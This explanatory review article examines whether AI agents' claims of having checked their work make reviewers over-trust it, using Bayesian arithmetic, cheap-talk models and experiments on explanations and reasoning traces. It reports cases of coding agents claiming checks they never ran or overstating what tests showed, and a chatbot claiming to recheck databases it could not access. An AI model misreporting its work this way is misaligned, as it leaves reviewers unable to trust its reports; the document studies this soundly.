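# Whether an AI's account of its own checking raises reviewers' trust beyond its accuracy

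## What it means to trust an AI's work more than its accuracy warrants

When an AI system delivers work, it often includes an account of how it produced and checked the result. For example, a coding assistant may write that all tests pass, or a research assistant may attach sources and add "I verified this". Verification language is wording that presents an output as checked, tested, sourced or carefully reasoned. The reviewer is the person or other AI system that decides whether to accept the output. Researchers in human-computer interaction, software engineering and AI evaluation have each studied parts of the question of whether verification language makes reviewers accept work more readily than it deserves.

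The clearest cases come from software, because coding agents (AI programs that edit files and run commands on their own) leave a log of what they did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a real project. An agent was working on a pull request, which is a proposed code change submitted with a description for review before it joins the main code. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which passed, pushed the result to a repository and reported "Done". The developer had to decide whether to trust that report.

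The developer noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts, and objected. After some searching, the agent found that it had pushed its work to the project's main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. The tests had in fact run and passed, but the work had not reached the pull request as requested.

"Done" was part of the agent's work report, its written account of what it changed, ran and found. A reviewer can check such an account against the execution record, the log of commands, outputs and file states. In this case, the record showed where the push had gone. But developers rarely follow each of an agent's actions, as Yang and colleagues point out, so they often rely mainly on the work report.

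### Trust, acceptance and accuracy

A researcher could test whether "Done" made the developer too trusting by asking in a questionnaire how much they trust the agent, observing whether they accept the work, or checking whether the decision to accept or reject it was right. Studies often use one of these measures in place of another, although they can give different results.

Trust is an attitude, whereas accepting advice is a behavior that an observer can see directly. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), following the human-factors researchers Lee and See, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. A client may distrust a bank adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available, while another may trust the adviser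 in general but turn down a particular recommendation. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence all affect what people do with advice, which is why *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calls trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Stated reliance therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior. The two are related, but much too weakly to predict from a questionnaire score what a reviewer will accept.

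Researchers who study programming tools often make the opposite mistake and infer attitudes from behavior. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, criticize studies, some by employees of companies that sell the tools, that treat a high acceptance rate for generated code as trust. Many developers use AI assistants even though they distrust their accuracy, so use and trust are not the same. Surveys are limited in a different way, because they record attitudes and not behavior. When Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners to compare AI-authored with human-authored pull requests, 64.9% reported lower initial trust in the AI-authored ones. These answers don't show what the same people would do with a particular pull request, and Rahman and colleagues do not treat the individual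 questions as validated measures of trust.

How often people agree with an AI does not show whether it was right when they agreed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found eight that reported this agreement rate. A reviewer who accepts nine out of ten outputs, when nine are correct, may have rejected a correct output and accepted the incorrect one, even though the acceptance rate matches the system's accuracy.

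The correct-acceptance rate is the share of an AI's correct outputs that a reviewer accepts, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of incorrect outputs accepted. Accepting an incorrect output is overreliance, so the false-acceptance rate measures how often a reviewer over-relies on the AI when it is wrong.

Discrimination is how well a reviewer tells correct outputs from incorrect ones, apart from any general readiness to accept. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using signal detection theory. Let H be the rate at which a reviewer accepts correct outputs, F the rate at which they accept incorrect ones, and z the function that converts a rate into its position on a normal curve. Discrimination is then d′ = z(H) − z(F). General readiness to accept is measured by c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where a negative c means a leaning toward acceptance. If a reviewer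 becomes more accepting of everything, c falls and d′ stays the same. If d′ rises, the reviewer has become better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

Calibration is the match between a reviewer's trust in outputs and how often those outputs are correct. It differs from discrimination, which is the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Someone who gives every output of an 80%-accurate system an 80% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated overall but has no idea which outputs are wrong.

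### Why better decisions can hide more accepted errors

Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time and a reviewer sees 100 of its outputs. At first the outputs don't mention any checking, and the reviewer accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then the system starts to say in every output, right or wrong, that it checked its work, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones.

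| Per 100 outputs | Bare outputs | With verification language |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 16 | 8 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 12 | 8 |
| Right decisions in total | 76 | 80 |

The reviewer's overall accuracy rises from 76% to 80%, but accepted errors also rise, from 8% to 12% of all outputs. The share of accepted outputs that are correct falls from 89% (64 of 72) to 86% (72 of 84). Measuring only accuracy would make this look like a success, and measuring only trust or acceptance probably would too. If the wording has also made the reviewer more confident in what they accept, trust has risen while the accuracy of the accepted work has fallen.

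Discrimination has not improved either. By the formula above, d′ falls slightly, from 1.09 to 1.03, while the criterion c falls from −0.29 to −0.77, so nearly all of the change comes from reviewers being more willing to accept the work.

The gain in accuracy comes from the mix of outputs. With four correct outputs for every wrong one, the false-acceptance rate can rise almost four times as much as the correct-acceptance rate before overall accuracy suffers. If the AI were right only half the time, the same change in the reviewer's behavior would cut accuracy from 70% to 65%. Schoeffer and colleagues work out the extreme case, a reviewer who cannot tell right from wrong at all. If such a reviewer accepts a share A of the outputs of a system with accuracy p, the expected accuracy of the decisions is

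A·p + (1 − A)(1 − p).

For any system that is right more than half the time, this grows with A. Pushing a reviewer who can't tell correct outputs from incorrect ones to accept more will therefore always look like an improvement, until the reviewer accepts everything and does as well as the AI alone. In the invented example, the reviewer who reads verification language scores 80%, the same score as accepting all 100 outputs without a reviewer.

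With the AI's reassuring words, the reviewer rejects eight fewer good outputs but accepts four more bad ones. If accepting a bad output does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a good one, as it easily might with a security flaw, the reviewer is better off without the reassuring words.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which something close to this happened. It had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical data, with an explanation for each. The first group accepted 67.8% of the correct advice and the second 77.4%, and their decisions were right 61.8% and 66.9% of the time. Accepted errors made up 14.1% of all trials in the first group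 and 16.1% in the second. The fuller display made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not help them find its mistakes. The rise in accepted errors is less certain, because the differences on the AI's wrong answers across all four versions of the display were within the range of chance. The study also tested explanations of car prices rather than claims that somebody ran a test, but the same arithmetic applies to both. When an AI is usually right, agreeing with it more often can make decisions more accurate overall even if people also accept more of its errors.

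AI recommendations can also change how much evidence people require without changing their overall accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some participants got recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of participants who worked without AI, but the recommendations lowered the amount of evidence they needed before answering yes and changed the kinds of error they made.

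Accepting an AI's work more often is not a fault in itself. Berger and colleagues analyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, in medicine, misinformation detection and other fields, and found that people were, if anything, too reluctant to change their minds. When they disagreed with an AI that was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. Reviewers like these could reasonably trust AI more. A claim of having checked, meaning a statement that a particular check took place and what it showed, can be a good reason to do so if it accompanies correct work at a higher rate than incorrect work (the ratio of the two rates is its likelihood ratio).

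In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) fairly object that the usual definition of "overreliance" blames people for bad luck. In the invented example, a reviewer who can't check anything, and for whom both kinds of mistake are equally bad, does best to accept all 100 outputs. By the usual definition, that reviewer "overrelies" 20 times without making a poor choice. Guo and colleagues instead examine cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They divide any shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and the loss from following it on the wrong occasions. The simpler definition is still useful for counting the errors that got through, but it can't show by itself that the reviewer was careless.

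### Performed checking

Reviewers can also misjudge an AI system's work because its account of its checking is wrong. In performed checking, the system reports checks that it did not do, or that do not establish what it says they do.

In the simplest case, an agent reports a check it never ran, such as writing "all tests pass" when the execution record contains no test command. Yang and colleagues found agents making the same kind of mistake about their edits. One agent listed seven places where it said it had added a tooltip, including a chart button, but it had added only supporting code at the button.

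The other form is harder to spot because a real check took place, but the claim goes beyond it. The 225 passing tests in the opening case are an example, because they had no bearing on where the code went. In another case that Yang and colleagues collected, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested its startup against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the user's next attempt. Another agent announced that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check that described the previous version. A third agent ran a tool that scans code for errors, kept only the output line about how many files it had checked, and reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages.

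Neither form implies an intent to deceive. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) similarly defines the related term "false success" as an agent asserting that it has completed a task when the state of its environment shows otherwise. An outsider can observe this mismatch, but the definition doesn't specify its cause. The agent may have misread an output or lost track of which version it tested, and reviewers can seldom tell which from a log of commands.

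Performed checking also does not mean that the work is bad. Code can be correct even if nobody tested it, and Yang and colleagues note that a claim with a gap in its support may still be true. They found that 37.24% of 435 sampled work reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim, but the share of faulty code could be higher or lower.

A reviewer's trust can be reasonable and still be incorrect. Baltes and colleagues explain that philosophers call trust justified when it rests on good evidence and well-grounded when it matches what the trusted party can actually do. In their example, a person trusts someone because of forged performance reports, so the trust is justified but not well-grounded. A developer may be in the same position when reading "all tests pass" from an agent whose earlier reports were accurate. Reading the report more carefully would not help, because the problem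 is that the record of the agent's work doesn't support it. If a check never ran, searching the record for the missing command will usually reveal that. If a check ran but doesn't establish what the report claims, the record shows a command that succeeded, and the reviewer has to know the task well enough to ask what that success proves.

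## When a claim of having checked is evidence

A reviewer who reads "tests pass" should become more confident in the work only if that sentence appears more often with correct work than with incorrect work. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. In terms of odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false), it reads

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

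The prior odds are the reviewer's odds that the work is correct before reading the claim, and the posterior odds are the reviewer's odds after reading it. The likelihood ratio is the share of correct work that includes the claim divided by the share of incorrect work that includes it.

Suppose that 80% of an agent's work is correct, which makes the prior odds 4 to 1. The agent writes "tests pass" on 95% of its correct work and 85% of its incorrect work. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, so the claim raises the odds to about 4.5 to 1, and the reviewer's confidence that the work is correct should rise from 80% to about 82%. Equivalently, out of 1,000 outputs, 760 correct ones and 170 incorrect ones carry the claim, and 760 is about 82% of 930.

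A reviewer who assumes that only 20% of incorrect work comes with a claim of having checked will use a likelihood ratio of 4.75 and arrive at odds of 19 to 1 that the work is correct, or a probability of 95%. That is about 13 percentage points too high, and the difference is excess trust. The reviewer underestimated how often the agent claims to have checked faulty work, though the reasoning from that estimate was sound.

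The table shows how much depends on that rate. In every row, 80% of the work is correct, and 95% of the correct work comes with a claim of having checked.

| Incorrect work that carries the claim | Likelihood ratio | Chance that work with the claim is correct | Chance that work without it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.75 | 95% | 20% |
| 50% | 1.90 | 88% | 29% |
| 85% | 1.12 | 82% | 57% |
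| 95% | 1.00 | 80% | 80% |

The claim in the bottom row is what Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) calls a neutral signal, one that leaves every prior belief unchanged. In the row above, a missing claim is more informative than a claim, but only 7% of outputs lack one. The reviewer's excess trust also grows as the agent gets worse. If only half of the agent's work were correct, the same false assumption would lead the reviewer to put the chance that an output is correct at 83%, when the evidence supports 53%.

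An agent can reach the 85% rate in two ways. It may run its tests on every job and report the results truthfully, but with tests so weak that 85% of faulty work passes them. Or it may have good tests, which only 20% of faulty work would pass, but run them on fewer than one job in five and write "tests pass" on all the others. The claim is about equally poor evidence from either agent, although the first never makes a false statement.

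### Claims that cost nothing to make

Economists call communication cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending a message and the receiver cannot verify it. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender who knows something the receiver does not chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel show that the sender will divide the possible facts into ranges and report only which range the truth falls in. The closer the two parties' preferences are, the more the receiver can learn. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2024), the sender can reveal everything when the parties' interests are identical, but the receiver learns nothing from the messages when their interests are directly opposed.

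An agent that benefits equally from acceptance whether or not its work is correct has no reason to reserve "tests pass" for correct work. If the sentence makes acceptance more likely, it helps the agent on faulty work too, so it will become as common on incorrect work as on correct work, which is the bottom row of the table. This can happen without the agent planning it. If the people or programs that grade a model's answers in training prefer reports containing the sentence, and don't find out whether the tests ran, training will make the sentence more common on both correct and incorrect work.

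The cheap-talk model fits AI agents badly in two respects. First, its sender knows the truth, whereas an agent may not know whether its work is correct or may have lost track of what it tested, so its report can be uninformative even without a conflict of interest. Second, the model's receiver knows how the sender behaves and discounts each message by the right amount, so the 13-point gap could not persist. Real reviewers have to learn from experience how often an agent makes the claim about faulty work, and companies may replace the underlying AI model before reviewers have learned this. Cheap talk therefore explains why the claim loses its value, but not why reviewers might keep believing it.

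### Claims that a reviewer can verify

Cheap-talk models assume that lying carries no penalty, while models of verifiable disclosure assume an infinite one (Duke University lecture notes, 2025). *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box of up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as they like, but anything they say must be true, and the buyer can count the apples afterwards for free. If the seller states that there are at least six apples, the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. The buyer takes silence as a sign that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to disclose the true number.

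Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal data about a product but cannot misreport them. He also considers a buyer who has time for only a few data points. The salesman shows the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. Work reports resemble the second case because they condense a long log into a few lines. The agent described earlier that reported "All clean" had kept only the output line giving the number of files it scanned, and Milgrom's buyer would have taken the missing lines as bad news.

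These results hold only for statements that somebody can verify. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to test. "All 42 login tests pass on the submitted version" can be checked as the diamond's weight can, while "I carefully verified the solution" is as vague as the doctor's claim. But even the precise statement can be false when an agent makes it, and rerunning the tests takes time.

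Reviewers can also be wrong to assume the worst about what an agent leaves out. Milgrom's full-disclosure result requires that the buyer can detect when the seller is holding something back. An agent may leave out a result because it lost track of it. In the worked example, 57% of the work with no claim of checking is correct.

Grossman's model also requires something after the sale that rewards sellers according to their true quality. When quality is too costly to verify, a warranty against breakdown can serve instead. A coding agent can't compensate anyone for a bug that appears next month, but the person or company that deploys the agent can. In *The Testimony Gap*, the philosophers Sparrow and Flenady (2025) similarly hold that machines' "assertions" can justify belief or action only where people accept responsibility for them.

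In most real communication, lying is neither free nor impossible. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these as the extremes of a continuum. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models a sender with two channels, one for free messages and one where misreporting has a cost. This is closer to a coding agent's situation, because the agent's work report is free text, while the software that runs its commands writes the execution record, which is harder to misstate. As the cost of misreporting shrinks, Kartik's model approaches pure cheap talk. By the same reasoning, a log that the agent can edit, or that it retypes into its report, is little better evidence than the sentence "tests pass".

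### Taking a speaker's word

Philosophers have long asked whether a hearer may by default believe what a speaker says or needs independent reasons to think the speaker reliable. Their answers assume human speakers. An AI agent is an unusual test of those answers because its reliability at the task can differ from its reliability in reporting its own actions. For example, an agent's code might be correct 95% of the time while its statements about which tests it ran are true only 60% of the time.

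Reductionists, whose tradition goes back to David Hume, require independent reasons for believing testimony. One version requires evidence that testimony in general is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains critics' objection that testimony is not a single category, since the same people may be reliable about their taste in music and unreliable about politics. Similarly, a reviewer who relied on the imagined agent's good average over all its statements would believe too many of its claims about testing.

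Another objection, which the encyclopedia credits to Tony Coady, is that people can usually confirm testimony only with more testimony. A reviewer who asks an agent whether it ran the tests is in the same position. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* (2025) describes two lawyers fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT to confirm that the cases existed, it answered that it had looked them up again in legal databases, which it could not access. Current agents often can check, so a reviewer can no longer dismiss such a reply as impossible.

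Non-reductionists such as Thomas Reid and Coady hold that people may believe what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it. Reid thought humans are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe others. A related argument is that words could not keep their shared meanings unless most statements were true. Neither argument gives much support to the imagined agent's claims about testing. A model can use words with their ordinary meanings and still misreport its own actions. A reviewer also has a reason for doubt if they know that over a third of sampled work reports contained a false or unsupported claim.

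*Against Gullibility* (Fricker, 1994) rejects a general right to trust and asks the hearer to assess each speaker's sincerity and competence on the topic. Fricker allows hearers to presume competence on simple matters, such as what the speaker had for breakfast, but not on subjects where people are often wrong. When a human programmer says "I ran the tests", that is a simple matter, whereas "the code is correct" needs more support. For the imagined agent, "I ran the tests" needs more support than "the code is correct". Fricker's presumption rests on the common knowledge that people are nearly always right about their own recent past, and nobody has comparable knowledge about AI agents in general. Her approach handles the case best because it leads the reviewer to ask for separate evidence about the agent's code and about its reports.

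Her account of how hearers detect insincerity is harder to apply because it relies partly on tone of voice and manner, which a written report lacks. Readers may judge by style instead, but Magnus argues that fluent, expert-sounding prose accompanies knowledge in humans but not in chatbots, which learn to imitate the prose directly. He infers this from how the models work and doesn't measure it. It is also unclear whether a language model can be sincere or insincere, and *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that current models cannot make assertions. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) sets aside models' beliefs and intentions and examines what conditions must hold when professionals rely on their output. A reviewer can also set beliefs and intentions aside, since the likelihood ratio depends only on how often a claim of having checked accompanies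 correct and incorrect work.

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation even while trusting one another, much as pedestrians in a crowd keep half an eye on everyone's path. Ideally, people would adjust their trust to the topic, the audience and the circumstances, but that takes effort, so they often rely on a general impression of the speaker. If reviewers do this with an agent, its good code will lead them to believe its claims about testing more than they should.

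Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues that speakers are honest largely because hearers are on guard. Reviewers' vigilance can have this effect on an AI agent only if catching a false report has consequences, such as changing the model's later training or the customer's choice of product. Otherwise, vigilance protects the reviewer but doesn't make the next report more accurate.

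### When skipping the check is the better choice

Trusting a claim of having checked is often reasonable. Detailed claims may be better evidence than vague ones, since an agent that ran a command can copy the exact output, while one that did not must invent it. If a report with test names and counts accompanied 60% of correct work and 20% of incorrect work, the likelihood ratio would be 3, and a reviewer who was 80% confident that the work was correct should become 92% confident. Reviewers would need to measure how well detail separates correct work from incorrect work for each agent, because a model can also invent detail very easily.

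The other reason is that checking everything would take up much of the time the agent saves the reviewer. Milgrom suggests using his model to study when a buyer should rely on a salesman and when to pay for their own information. A reviewer can use simple arithmetic to decide when to rely on the agent's claim and when to check it.

Let q be the probability that the work is correct given everything in the report, k the cost of a check, d the probability that the check finds the fault if there is one, and L the loss from accepting faulty work instead of sending it back. Assume that the check never raises a false alarm and that the reviewer would otherwise accept the work. Accepting it unchecked has an expected loss of (1 − q)L. With a check, the expected loss is k + (1 − q)(1 − d)L. Skipping the check is the better choice when

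k > (1 − q)·d·L.

The right-hand side is the loss the check can be expected to prevent. False alarms would add to the work of checking and make skipping it more attractive.

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and finds 80% of faults, and an accepted fault takes two hours to repair. At the justified 82% confidence that an output is correct, the check saves about 17.5 minutes of repair time on average, so it is worth doing. A reviewer who is 95% confident expects it to save less than 5 minutes and skips it, losing about 7.5 minutes per output on average.

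Excess trust doesn't always change the decision to check. With these figures, checking is worthwhile at 82% confidence if a fault would take more than about 68 minutes to fix, and at 95% only if it would take more than 250 minutes. Both reviewers rightly skip the check when the fix would take half an hour, and both check when it would take a day. The excess trust does harm only when the fix would take between about 68 and 250 minutes.

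The value of a reviewer's check also depends on why the claim is weak evidence. If the agent always runs its tests but they are too weak, the reviewer needs a different test, because faulty work that passed once will pass again. If the agent has good tests but seldom runs them, rerunning them would expose about 76% of the faulty work the agent claims to have checked.

Occasional checks are more useful than the formula suggests, because they also show how often faulty work comes with the claim. Reviewers can start by looking back at ten faults they have already found. They should expect about two to have come with "tests pass" if the 20% assumption is right, and eight or nine if the true rate is 85%. This count leaves out undiscovered faults, and if reviewers have been skipping checks whenever they saw the claim, many of those faults will have come with it.

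## Experiments on explanations and reasoning traces

In the previous section's worked example, excess trust came from a wrong guess about how often faulty work arrives with a claim of having checked. Experiments can show whether people make such mistakes. Participants usually judge right and wrong answers from an AI system, while the researchers vary the text that accompanies each answer. How often participants accept the right and wrong answers then shows whether the text helped them tell the two apart or only made them readier to accept any answer. Most of these experiments have varied explanations rather than statements such as "I verified this". A language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as it can write "tests pass" about faulty code. But unlike a bare statement, an explanation gives readers something to inspect for faults.

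### Early experiments with explained answers

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) were skeptical of earlier evidence that explanations improve decisions. In the studies they reviewed, the AI was much more accurate than the participants. Explanations moved people's accuracy closer to the AI's, but the AI alone would have done better. People can make that kind of gain just by agreeing with the AI more often, as the first section explained.

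Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people and, after screening, kept about 100 for each version of each task. Some participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered questions from a law school admission test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions.

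Explanations did not significantly improve participants' decisions on any task. On the beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% with an explanation of the AI's choice. On both the beer reviews and the test questions, such explanations tended to improve decisions when the AI was right and worsen them when it was wrong, and these effects largely canceled out. Explanations written by a human expert did no better than automatic ones on the reviews, so poor explanation quality probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement.

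The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation of its choice did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on books. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they may have begun to discount what the AI told them after it made a few obvious mistakes.

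*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations written by a language model. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims. Half the claims were false, and their writers had designed them to fool readers. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time. People with no help were right 59% of the time, people who read ChatGPT's verdict and explanation 74%, and people who read passages from Wikipedia 73%. Reading the passages took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the explanation.

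Although the averages were similar, the effect of the explanations depended heavily on whether ChatGPT was right. Explanations raised people's accuracy from 61% to 87% when ChatGPT was right and lowered it from 49% to 35% when ChatGPT was wrong, so people accepted 65% of its wrong verdicts. Because the comparison group saw no verdict, the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of being told an answer.

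When some participants rejected ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, their most common reason, in about 41% of cases, was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said a claim was false about where a man died and was buried, but then gave facts that showed it was true. One participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

### Sources and visible contradictions

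*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people that separated the explanation from the answer. Each participant answered eight factual yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional assistant named Theta, which was right on four of them. Sometimes Theta gave only an answer, and sometimes it added an explanation, three links to sources, or both. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct, so every explanation argued only for the answer given.

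| What accompanied the answer | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Agreement with wrong answers is high in the top row because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answers to these questions tended to sound more plausible than the right ones.

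Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer, and Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, an explanation raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. That drop matters for review because reviewers often discover errors by asking questions.

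Sources, by contrast, lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant. But when Theta gave both sources and an explanation, agreement with wrong answers went back up to 76.9%, close to the level without sources.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% when they ignored the links and 19.5% when no links were shown. People who click may be more careful, so these figures don't prove that reading the sources improved their accuracy. The links in this experiment led to real, relevant pages, but Kim and colleagues warn that irrelevant or invented sources could do harm by making wrong answers look better supported.

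Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta said that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not plan these contradictions, so the comparison is between different questions. The three questions with contradictory explanations may have been easier for other reasons. Still, the result fits the reasons participants gave Si and colleagues for rejecting ChatGPT's verdicts.

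### Medical students with explained advice

Most participants in these studies knew little about the questions they faced, but *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth year in Wuhan, China. For each of 15 cases, the students divided 100 points among five drugs according to how likely each was to be the right one, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. They were paid according to the accuracy of these probabilities, under a rule that rewarded honest answers.

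GPT-4o was right in 73.4% of cases, while the students had scored 61.7% on a preliminary test. About half of the students saw only GPT-4o's advice, and the others also saw its medical reasoning.

| | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the correct drug, advice only | 87.4 | 14.3 |
| Points on the correct drug, advice with explanation | 93.7 | 9.4 |
| Accuracy implied by the students' updating, advice only | 83.9% | 75.8% |
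| Accuracy implied by the students' updating, advice with explanation | 88.2% | 79.2% |

Explanations added 6.3 points when the advice was right and took away 4.9 when it was wrong. The advice was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong, so the students gained 3.3 points on average. The invented example in the first section has the same pattern, in which decisions improve on average but the errors that get through become worse.

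Most of the harm occurred when students had first favored the correct drug and GPT-4o recommended a wrong one. These students kept 35.7 points on the correct drug after seeing the advice alone, but only 21.3 after reading an explanation. A human reviewer is most useful in these cases. When students began with a wrong drug and GPT-4o recommended the correct one, explanations raised the points on the correct drug from 74.6 to 88.4.

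The lower half of the table shows how accurate the students' changes of mind imply they thought the AI was. Suppose a student gives each of the five drugs 20 points and then puts 88 on the one GPT-4o recommends. A perfect Bayesian would do this only if they believed GPT-4o was right 88% of the time. Khanna and colleagues make the same calculation for other starting points, assuming that the AI's errors fall evenly on the remaining drugs. They report that students treated explained advice as 15.2 percentage points more accurate than it was.

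The explanations had a smaller effect than that figure suggests. It covers only the cases in which GPT-4o was right, and students already overrated the accuracy of unexplained advice in those cases by 10.9 points. A student who could recognize good advice would also be justified in trusting it more than the AI's average accuracy warrants, and in trusting bad advice less. A fairer measure covers all the advice, weighted by how often GPT-4o was right. By that measure, trust exceeded accuracy by about 12 points with explanations and 8 without, so explanations added about 4 points.

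Khanna and colleagues argue that explanations also made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because explanations raised the number of changes of mind more after wrong advice than after right advice. But wrong advice probably contradicts students' first choices more often, which gives them more chances to change their minds. Judging by the implied accuracies, students trusted right advice more than wrong advice by 8 points without explanations and by 9 points with them, so their ability to tell the two apart seems to have hardly changed.

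The experiment also tested whether stating uncertainty helps. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw GPT-4o's top two choices with a probability for each. When the advice was wrong, explanations reduced the points students put on the correct drug by 6.6 in the version with probabilities and by 3.1 in the version with one recommendation, where the reduction was not statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues conclude that probabilities make the problem worse. Yet students who saw both probabilities and an explanation still put more points on the correct drug (11.6) than students who saw a single recommendation, either without an explanation (10.4) or with one (7.3).

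To explain their results, Khanna and colleagues assume, based on how language models generate text, that a model's explanations are equally convincing whether its answer is right or wrong. If so, a convincing explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind about the answer. The experiments by Si and Kim and their colleagues suggest that the assumption is only roughly true, since some explanations of wrong answers contain contradictions that readers can notice.

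### Reasoning traces and two-sided explanations

Many AI systems now show users some of the text that the model produced before its answer, called a reasoning trace. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared these traces with other kinds of explanation. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, because they wanted participants who could follow an explanation but could seldom solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

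Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another saw DeepSeek R1's full trace, and a third saw a short summary of it, which is closer to what the largest AI companies show their users. The other two groups saw explanations that a different model wrote after the fact. One was one-sided, and the other was two-sided, giving reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong.

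The table adds d′, the measure of discrimination introduced in the first section, calculated from the acceptance rates.

| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
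| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

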